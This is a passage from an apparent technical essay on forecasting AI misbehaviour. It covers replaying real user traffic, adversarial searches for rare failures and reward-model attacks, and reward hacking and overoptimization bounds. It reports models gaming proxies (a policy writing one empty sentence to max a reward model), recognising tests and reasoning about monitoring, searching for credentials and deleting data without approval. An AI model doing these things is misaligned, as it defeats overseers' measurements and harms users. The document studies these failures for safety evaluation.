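Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 trajectories, the full records of an agent's steps, from OpenAI employees' use of the coding agent Codex. The simulator could consult the original trajectory, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge model was given one real and one simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these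 aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. In later tests with newer models, the figure was about 42%.

Checking a forecast against outcomes gives better evidence than a realism score, and OpenAI has done this for internal use. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in employees' coding work. When OpenAI monitored the real traffic, it saw increases similar in size to those it had forecast.

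*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens its customer service agents in simulated conversations. Tools that would change a customer's records return made-up responses, so the simulations don't test delays, stored data or side effects. Nubank uses them to filter out bad candidates and bases deployment decisions on results with real customers.

Realistic conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior as real use or a test. It labeled at least 98.9% of records from each kind of conventional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Williams and colleagues also found thoughts about how it would be graded or monitored in the model's written reasoning in 0.12% of real conversations and in as many as 76% of records from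 one group of alignment tests.

The match is less close when tools are simulated. For the Codex simulation of a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports signs that the model suspected a test in 9.6% of trajectories, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Some of the difference may reflect the model rather than the simulation, because the original traffic came from several models.

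### How recent the traffic should be

A long sampling window smooths out seasonal swings, but a short one is closer to what the new model will face. Williams and colleagues chose long windows and later had doubts. They tracked misbehavior rates week by week and found that, for the median behavior, rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. For the behaviors that varied most, the difference between models was larger. Some of the weekly variation arose because OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) during deployments, so users' habits may drift less than these figures suggest.

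Using only recent conversations makes the estimate less precise. The 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 cover just over seven weeks. A behavior that occurs at a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times in the whole sample but only about three times in the last week of it, and the relative standard error would rise from 22% to about 60%. A developer with heavy traffic can avoid this by drawing more conversations from the latest week. A developer with few users has to either include older conversations or accept a noisier estimate.

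A much older public sample gives less accurate estimates than recent conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to share in return for free access. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting estimates differed from real ChatGPT rates by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

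In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the old conversations produced errors about 37 times as large for six behaviors they singled out as tied to tools and multi-step work as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two user messages, and few involve this kind of work. The conversations' age seems to have mattered much less for uses already common in 2023.

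Old prompts can still trigger new failures. GPT-5.1 was the first model in the series to show calculator hacking, and it did so on WildChat prompts at about the rate seen in real use. Williams and colleagues found that their audit of simulated ChatGPT traffic would have caught the behavior before GPT-5.1's release. This is only one example, and the failure was fairly common, but it supports the claim that a representative sample can reveal problems nobody had thought to test for.

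The choice of cases may matter less for ranking models than for estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 ordinary chat prompts from WildChat and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios with contrived emergencies and temptations to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary misbehavior may be correlated with serious misbehavior, or that Petri's averages may mostly reflect ordinary failures. They don't claim to know which is right, and only the first would make everyday traffic a good guide to serious risks.

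### New uses and changing users

The 2.5-fold limit on error from the prefixes covers one step between two fairly similar models. Williams and colleagues warn against extending it to a release that greatly expands what a model can do. If a new model is the first that can operate a user's computer, earlier conversations will contain no requests for that, and the forecast will not cover it however many conversations the developer replays. A world event, a new outside tool or the start of the school year can also change what people ask.

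Past traffic is also only partly available. The ChatGPT sample excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive. The measured rates cover much, but not all, of ChatGPT use, and the outcomes used to check the forecasts came from the same filtered traffic.

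Another objection is that replaying a single reply does not show how users would respond to the new model. The prefix contains the old model's earlier answers and the user's reactions to them. A more obliging model might encourage the user to ask for more, but the replay stops before that can happen. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. Their error analysis also captures some adaptation because it uses real conversations with GPT-5.4 from its second and third weeks in use, but it would miss habits that develop over months.

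We would expect this to matter for emotional reliance, and the forecast for that behavior was three times too low. That doesn't prove the objection right. The prefixes can explain at most a 2.5-fold error, so the simulated environment must account for at least some of the gap.

The objection is stronger for agents that work for hours, since a step that looks harmless can be part of a harmful sequence. OpenAI argues in an article on long-running models that an evaluation should match the length of real trajectories as well as their distribution. After several incidents, it paused internal use of one such model and then built adversarial tests from the failures it had seen.

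### Frequency is not severity

The formula at the start of this argument counts failures as if they were all equally bad. Expected harm is better written as

harm = volume of use × sum over kinds of failure of (rate × severity).

A representative sample estimates how often each kind of failure occurs, but somebody has to judge how severe each kind is. A failure that is a thousand times rarer than another but ten thousand times worse contributes ten times as much expected harm, and a random sample may not contain a single instance of it. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

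Grading failures by severity helps when they are common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and rated misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. Astra received level 1 or 2 flags on 13.62% of tasks, more than 200 times as often as flags at level 3 or above. A single misbehavior rate would have reflected almost entirely minor lapses, such as overstated confidence.

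Even a total restricted to serious cases can hide a change in the mix of failures. Astra received fewer flags overall than GPT-5.6 Sol but more for searching for credentials, which could matter more to a security team than any of the improvements. The 34 serious flags are enough to show that Astra did better than its predecessor on these tasks. But they average only about three for each of the 11 kinds of misalignment that OpenAI tracked, too few to estimate reliably how often any particular serious failure occurs.

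## The case for searching for the worst cases

If an evaluator replays n representative conversations and sees no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. If each conversation fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np), which is less than 5% when p is above 3/n. A sample of 100,000 conversations with no failures is therefore still consistent with a rate of 3 per 100,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in a billion conversations.

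A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will happen about 100 times in a billion. A sample of 100,000 has a 1% chance of containing one, and an evaluator would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect behavior that is nearly impossible to observe in testing to appear with non-negligible frequency after a public release. The case for searching depends on some failures being so severe that even a hundred would matter, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon.

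Users can also make rare failures more common by seeking them out. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without trying to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, 1.6% of requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The answers were scored by an automated judge, and wrongly flagging one answer in 10,000 would be enough to flag 63% of requests. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B is well below that, which suggests that the judge errs less often, at least on that model's answers.

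Rewording a request can have a larger effect than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain paraphrases of each request. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase.

Optimizing against a proxy has a similar effect, as when type D grew from one response in a hundred to about one in six. Good average agreement between the proxy and the objective before optimization gives little protection against this. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) points out that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on inputs unlike that data.

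### Defining the worst case

Distributionally robust evaluation gives "worst case" an exact meaning. The evaluator chooses a set S of permitted distributions and reports the lowest agreement on any of them:

worst-case agreement(S) = the minimum of agreement(Q) over all distributions Q in S.

S might contain every mixture of some listed groups, such as groups of patients. As *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) explains, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group, so the result is the lowest group score. Splitting an easy group into several can raise an equally weighted average of the group scores, but it can't raise the minimum. Splitting a hard group can lower the minimum, though, and small groups give noisy estimates.

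S can also contain every distribution in which no case is more than k times as common as in ordinary use. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) shows that the worst of these distributions consists of the worst 1/k of the ordinary cases. So if a proxy misorders a share e of ordinary pairs, its worst-case error is k × e, capped at 100%. In the four-type example, e is 2.1% under the base policy.

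| Largest permitted increase in a pair's frequency (k) | Worst-case pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 98% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 24 | 50% |
| 48 or more | 0% |

The worst-case accuracy depends almost entirely on k, and the example suggests that no value of k is satisfactory. Mild optimization made pairs of C and D about 57 times as common. Any k large enough to include the mildly optimized policy gives a worst-case accuracy of 0%, even though accuracy under that policy was 41% and its responses were better on average than the base policy's. A smaller k gives a higher worst-case accuracy but excludes a policy that a developer might well train.

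*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) presents a method for estimating performance on the worst subpopulation of at least a given size. The evaluator chooses that minimum size and the attributes that define subpopulations, including in combination. The choice of attributes matters as much as the size. If an evaluator used only topic and length, the method would average flattering answers with honest ones of the same topic and length.

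These methods also reweight only cases already in the sample. If a sample from the base policy contains no type D responses, worst-case accuracy comes out at 100% for every k. Finding type D responses then requires searching outside the sample.

### Searching for reward model errors

One way to search for the worst cases is to edit an existing test. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench and changed them in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typos or putting quotation marks around it. Ten reward models that were near the top of RewardBench at the time lost accuracy on the edited pairs.

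In RewardBench's math problems, the correct solution always gave its final answer in a box and the incorrect one gave it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original accuracy had evidently come from recognizing the format. No sample of the original math problems, however large, could have revealed this, because the boxed answer was always the correct one.

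The edits also changed which reward model was most accurate. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

Wu and colleagues designed their edits without reference to any particular model, and they expected a search aimed at one model to do more damage. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores above average but a different reward model scores very low. The second reward model roughly stood in for human judgment during the search, and people judged the results afterward. An attack succeeded if the target scored the language model's answer higher than another answer but people preferred the other answer.

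The search succeeded 100%, 83% and 79% of the time against three leading reward models, on about 50 pairs each. An older method that replaces words with synonyms succeeded 13% to 20% of the time. The successful answers were often plainly bad. Some just repeated the prompt, and others had nonsense in the middle of a long text.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 such answers to a reward model's training data as examples to reject, and repeated the search and retraining once. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, but a language model trained against the new reward model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained against the old one. This is probably the best argument for adversarial testing of proxies, since an evaluator using only the benchmark would have seen almost no difference between the two reward models.

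### Estimating how rare a failure is

A search can show that a failure is possible, but a developer deciding what to fix first also needs to know how likely it is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes direct estimates of a rare event's probability from forecasts of how risk grows from a small test to a large deployment.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method that can predict, from a test of 1,000 queries, how bad the worst of 100,000 is likely to be. For each test query, they measure p, the probability that a single answer shows the unwanted behavior, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight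 line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the highest score among the 100,000.

The forecasting method was tested on automatically written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When it was used to forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That margin is wide, but it may be enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled real answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

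Jones and colleagues assumed that later queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries. Their method therefore allows for more queries but not for a different mix of queries, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt.

A search for severe cases can also estimate their probability. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) draw 1,000 prompts from a specified distribution and keep the 10% that produce the most severe behavior. They then generate variations on those prompts, discard any that fall below the minimum severity of that 10%, and again keep the worst 10%. Each selection multiplies the probability by 0.1, so if a third of the prompts in the third round reach the target severity, the estimated probability of reaching it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.3%.

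Eshra and colleagues used 3,700 prompts to estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, produces at least 20,000 tokens in response to about one prompt in 3,000. Random sampling with the same number of prompts would have found about one such response. In four other settings, their method's average estimates agreed with those from random sampling, but they do not claim that it is accurate at much lower probabilities.

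The estimates still depend on the reference distribution. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts with a random procedure that uses another model's vocabulary, and most users would never type anything similar. For one Nemotron model, the estimated probability of an overlong answer was 54.5% with one vocabulary and 0.93% with another. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under a common distribution, not as measures of how often models fail in actual use.

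### Objections to adversarial testing

The most common objection is that a failure rate on adversarial cases does not predict the rate in use. OpenAI's experience with difficult prompts supports this, and Jones and colleagues add that an optimized search can find failures too rare to occur in practice. Bukharin and colleagues' results also support it. When they trained a language model against each of the three reward models for three times the best number of steps, only 18% to 24% of its answers counted as successful attacks, a much lower rate than the dedicated search achieved.

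This is a good reason not to quote an attack's success rate as a forecast, but a weaker reason not to search for the worst cases, because a failure's frequency can change quickly once somebody has an incentive to cause it. A prompt that nobody would write by chance can become common after one user finds it and shares it.

Results also depend on the searcher's skill and budget. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a math problem. Rewording a solution usually changed its score by less than 0.1. Searching for short strings of tokens to insert raised the average score of flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95 on a small Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.44 on a larger Qwen model.

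A tester who stopped there might have called the Qwen model robust. But when Tiwari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the Qwen model's score, the score reached its maximum within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The language model had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. The Qwen model checks for the first wrong step, so it found no error in an answer with no steps. The language model was small and could solve hardly any of the problems before training, so the fall in accuracy matters less than the perfect score for an empty answer.

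Evaluators can partly meet this objection by using several kinds of search and reporting the method and budget of each. This makes comparisons between models fairer, provided they run the same searches on each model, but it doesn't show how much a better searcher would find.

A third concern is that fixing the failures a search has found may leave others in place. After two rounds of retraining, Bukharin and colleagues' search no longer succeeded, but this shows only that the reward model resisted that particular search. Adding more than about 1,000 of the answers it had found to the training data made the resulting language model worse, and they suspect the answers were too similar to one another. The search also misses any error that both of its reward models share.

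Wu and colleagues give some grounds for optimism. They trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase, and then tested it on the other edits. On ordinary chat, these edits lowered its accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 15.9 for a reward model trained in the usual way. The training therefore helped with edits it had not included, but about half of the loss remained, and accuracy on the original chat pairs fell from 93.6% to 90.5%.

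### What a found failure establishes

One confirmed failure disproves a claim that a system never fails in that way, however unusual the case is and however long the search took.

Finding a failure also gives a lower bound on worst-case error over any permitted set that includes the searcher's cases. People judged 83% of the attacks on the Llama-Nemotron reward model successful, so its accuracy on the pairs that search produced was at most about 17%. Its worst-case accuracy over any set that includes those pairs can't be higher. A better search could only lower this figure. Bounds of this type can also guide a search. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on finding very rare behaviors, describes a "propensity bound" that gives the searching model a smoother training signal when the behavior almost never appears.

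Both conclusions depend on judging the cases the search finds correctly, which is harder than judging ordinary ones. When a language model, Llama 405B, replaced the human judges, the measured success rate against the Llama-Nemotron reward model fell from 83% to 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adversarial answers fool automated judges too. A search usually produces few enough cases for people to check.

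A search that finds no failures establishes much less. If a searcher makes 1,000 independent attempts to find a failure and none succeeds, the rule of three puts that searcher's success rate below about 3 in 1,000. This doesn't limit the failure rate in ordinary use, because the attempts are not a random sample of it, and a different searcher might find a failure on the first try.

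## The case for measuring agreement after optimization

A developer who trains a policy against a proxy is also searching for responses that the proxy scores highly, even if they only mean to improve the policy. A response can score high because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. Users then see only the trained policy's responses, so the proxy's errors on responses that the policy has stopped producing no longer affect them.

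In the four-type example, types A and B together make up less than 1% of responses after strong optimization, so whether the proxy can tell them apart now matters little. Its ranking of C against D matters much more, and the proxy gets that backwards. That comparison makes up 0.9% of the counted pairs under the base policy and 96% after strong optimization. A developer who intends to optimize can use agreement on any other distribution only to predict agreement on the responses that optimization will produce. The same worry is behind Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

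### The overoptimization curves of 2022

Overoptimization is the stage at which further gains on the proxy come with losses on the objective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the size of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a stronger reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, to stand in for the objective. It was used to label 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response in each pair marked as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score throughout.

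One question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and that answer's gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the answer the proxy scored highest among 30,000 for this question, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55. Averaged over many questions, the gold score followed a smooth curve.

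Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score was close to

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d),

where α and β are numbers fitted separately for each method and proxy. The first sets how quickly the objective rises at the start, and the second how quickly the gains wear away. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

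- For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β).
- For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β × exp(α/β − 1).

Under best-of-n, the gain falls to zero at twice the distance at which it peaks. Under reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite.

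"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and the formula still fitted when tested up to 60,000. This was a true advance prediction, but it covered a narrower range than the values of n suggest. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so multiplying n by 60 increased d, the square root of that divergence, only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

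Larger proxies tolerated more optimization. Under reinforcement learning, α was about the same for proxies of every size, while β fell as the proxy grew. By the formula above, a smaller β moves the peak to a larger d and, if the peak is beyond d = 1, also makes it higher. More training data also helped once a proxy had at least about 2,000 comparisons; proxies with fewer did hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

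Gao and colleagues attribute the shape of the curves to two kinds of error. If the proxy equals the objective plus independent, normally distributed noise, then a fixed share of any proxy gain is real:

real share = variance of the objective / (variance of the objective + variance of the noise).

With equal variances, the objective rises half as fast as the proxy and never falls. One proposed explanation for the observed decline is that optimization moves the policy toward responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better within that data but not outside it. If this is right, a sample from the base policy can reveal the error that slows the objective's rise, but little about the more damaging error that makes it fall.

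### What later experiments changed

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold gain each proxy reached at any n up to 8,192. The peak gain rose in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 multiplies the square root of log M by only 1.4.

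For the smallest proxy, the square-root rule and one based on log M fit almost equally well, accounting for 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation. The square-root rule fits the larger proxies better. Aouad and colleagues also prove, for an idealized model in which gold scores are normally distributed, that the achievable gain depends on the smaller of the KL divergence and roughly log M, so optimizing beyond that level brings no further gain. Their experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy, so the rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

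The finding about policy size looks less general than it did in 2022. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using as the proxy a language model that compares two stories and picks the better one. When the proxy wrote out its reasoning first, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked near training step 130 and the 4-billion one's near step 320, while two smaller policies peaked close to the end of the run, at about step 460. Raychev and colleagues measured steps rather than KL divergence, so this doesn't directly contradict the earlier result. But the larger policy in the 2022 experiments moved less in KL divergence per step, which would suggest a later peak, not an earlier one. When the proxy gave its verdict without reasoning, larger policies reached higher gold ratings, with no early peak.

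The reinforcement learning curve also fitted results from a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *RePO* (2025) fitted it with GPT-4's verdicts as the objective and the average score margin between preferred and rejected answers in place of d.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the objective rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the objective plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so best-of-n sampling can't do harm. The paper also describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the objective can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The shape depends on how the errors relate to the responses that optimization favors, which an average error rate under the base policy doesn't measure.

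### A proxy defined by its base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward under that policy, which excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

In the four-type example, strong optimization counts as hacking, but mild optimization doesn't, even though it has gone slightly past the peak. The definition therefore covers optimization that leaves people worse off than no optimization would, but not smaller losses.

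Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments:

- **Traffic.** The objective is a short commute and the proxy is average speed.
- **Pandemic.** The policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- **Glucose.** The policy doses insulin for a simulated patient. The objective is the patient's health, and the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
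- **Language model.** The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomato garden.** A robot waters plants on a grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered.

In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

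| Environment | Base policy | Optimized with no penalty | Optimized with the best chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty made outcomes worse in every case, even though the proxy correlated positively with the intended objective under the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the autonomous car learned to stop on an on-ramp and hold up everyone behind it, which raised the average speed because highway traffic could move faster.

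The last column shows that the same proxies were still useful when a penalty kept the policy near the base. It probably overstates how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the true reward, which a developer can't normally see. Gold reward models also call for caution. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train the language model directly on its "true" reward because they found that enough optimization could hack that too.

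For agents that act over many steps, the penalty's effect depends on what it compares. RLHF usually penalizes differences between the optimized policy's choices and the base policy's choices in a given state. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy by that measure, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy visits each state and action. With a chi-squared penalty on choices alone, the glucose policy ended slightly worse than the base policy, at −74.8. For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, the two comparisons are the same.

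### A lower bound on the gain

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much the objective must improve, given what happens to the proxy. Measure each gain in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

objective gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the optimized policy and the base policy. It equals the average, over the optimized policy, of each case's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the base policy, minus 1. It also determines how much information a reweighted sample retains. It is large whenever the optimized policy often produces cases that are very rare under the base policy.

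The proof starts from the base policy, under which the standardized proxy equals r times the standardized objective plus an error with variance 1 − r². Moving to another policy can change the average error, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the change is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Subtracting this maximum from the proxy's gain and dividing by r gives a lower bound on the objective's gain. The bound doesn't apply if the optimized policy produces anything that the base policy never does.

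Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter version:

objective gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

The guarantee comes from finding the worst objective that has the given correlation with the proxy, so no better guarantee is possible from the same figures. The four-type example, with r = 0.928, gives the following results.

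| | Mild optimization | Strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.90 | 2.72 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 3.7 | 41.3 |
| Proxy gain | 1.273 | 2.052 |
| Most that error could contribute | 0.718 | 2.398 |
| Bound from Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.60 | −0.37 |
| Bound from Liu and colleagues | 0.64 | −0.37 |
| Actual objective gain | 0.67 | −0.37 |

The bounds are very close to the real gains, and both the guaranteed gain and the real one reach zero when the penalty coefficient b is about 0.29. They are this close because, in this example, type D accounts for all of the proxy's errors and nearly all of the chi-squared divergence after strong optimization. That makes the objective almost the worst one compatible with a correlation of 0.93. If a policy moved just as far toward responses that the proxy scored accurately, the same formula would give a bound far below the real gain. Laidlaw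 and colleagues construct cases in which a policy could improve on both rewards, yet no policy has a bound above zero.

A developer who uses the bound still has reason to measure agreement after optimization, because a small sample from the base policy can give a misleading estimate of r. The developer can estimate the other quantities in the bound without knowing the objective, but r depends on how the proxy and the objective compare on base responses. A sample of fifty base responses may well contain no type D, in which case the proxy and the objective are identical on that sample. The developer would then estimate r as 1, the error term would vanish, and the formula would appear to guarantee that the entire proxy gain was real. After strong optimization, it would appear to guarantee a gain of more than two standard deviations when the objective had actually fallen. Fifty responses from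 the mildly optimized policy would almost certainly reveal the problem, because the chance that they contain no type D is below one in 10,000.

The bound also matters for choosing a penalty. Between mild and strong optimization, the KL divergence triples but the chi-squared divergence grows elevenfold, so a chi-squared penalty reacts much more sharply to the spread of type D. In the language model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues tried the same nine penalty strengths with each divergence. The chi-squared penalty beat the base policy at five strengths, spanning a hundredfold range, while the KL penalty did so at two. Their best results were close, at 16.94 and 16.81. The chi-squared penalty's main advantage was therefore that it was easier to set, which is valuable when the true reward can't be observed. In the pandemic simulator, however, the best KL penalty on state visits did better,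 reaching −10.24 against −10.68 for chi-squared.

### Why a small KL divergence may not protect

Developers often take a small KL divergence as a sign that the proxy still works for the optimized policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this inference can fail badly. They write the proxy as the objective plus an error and consider how likely very large errors are under the base policy. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

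Suppose errors have a heavy tail, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t. Consider a policy that matches the base policy except that it raises this chance to 10/t. This adds at least 10 to the average proxy score, whatever t is. The table compares how far this change moves the policy from the base policy under the heavy tail and under a light tail, where the chance is exp(−t).

| Error threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
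|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy's KL divergence can be made arbitrarily small by using rarer and more extreme errors. The objective hardly changes, because nearly all the responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", in which the proxy reward grows without limit while the objective stays at the base policy's level. With the light tail, raising the average error by 10 this way takes about 10 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) at either threshold, and no method can do it with less than about 7.6.

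Chi-squared divergence doesn't have this weakness if the proxy's variance under the base policy is finite. Raising the average proxy score by k standard deviations then requires a chi-squared divergence of at least k². Laidlaw and colleagues use this fact in one of their proofs.

It is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger model also on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored only about 1.9 above the Llama model's average, and it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average score by about 0.02. Two reward models from 2023 are too few to show how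 common the problem is across the many kinds of reward that developers use now. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as pass or fail on a test, can't produce it.

Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that it lets the objective rise without limit as the penalty weakens, but only if the error is independent of the objective and the objective has no upper limit. They think the independence assumption probably fails in practice. It fails in the four-type example, where the only error falls on a worthless response. Strong optimization still eliminates the gain in that example, even though no score exceeds 3.

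Heavy tails also limit what a sample taken after optimization can show. In the second row of the table, the extreme error appears in one response in 100,000, so a few hundred responses would probably look normal. The harm here is that the optimization is wasted and users get about the same quality as before. A developer could detect this by checking whether the objective had improved.

### Measuring before the full run

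The distribution needed to measure agreement after optimization doesn't exist until somebody has run the optimization. By then the developer has paid for the run, and if the optimized policy is dangerous, it may already have begun to cause harm. But the developer can approximate the distribution beforehand, and best-of-n sampling is the method that takes the least compute.

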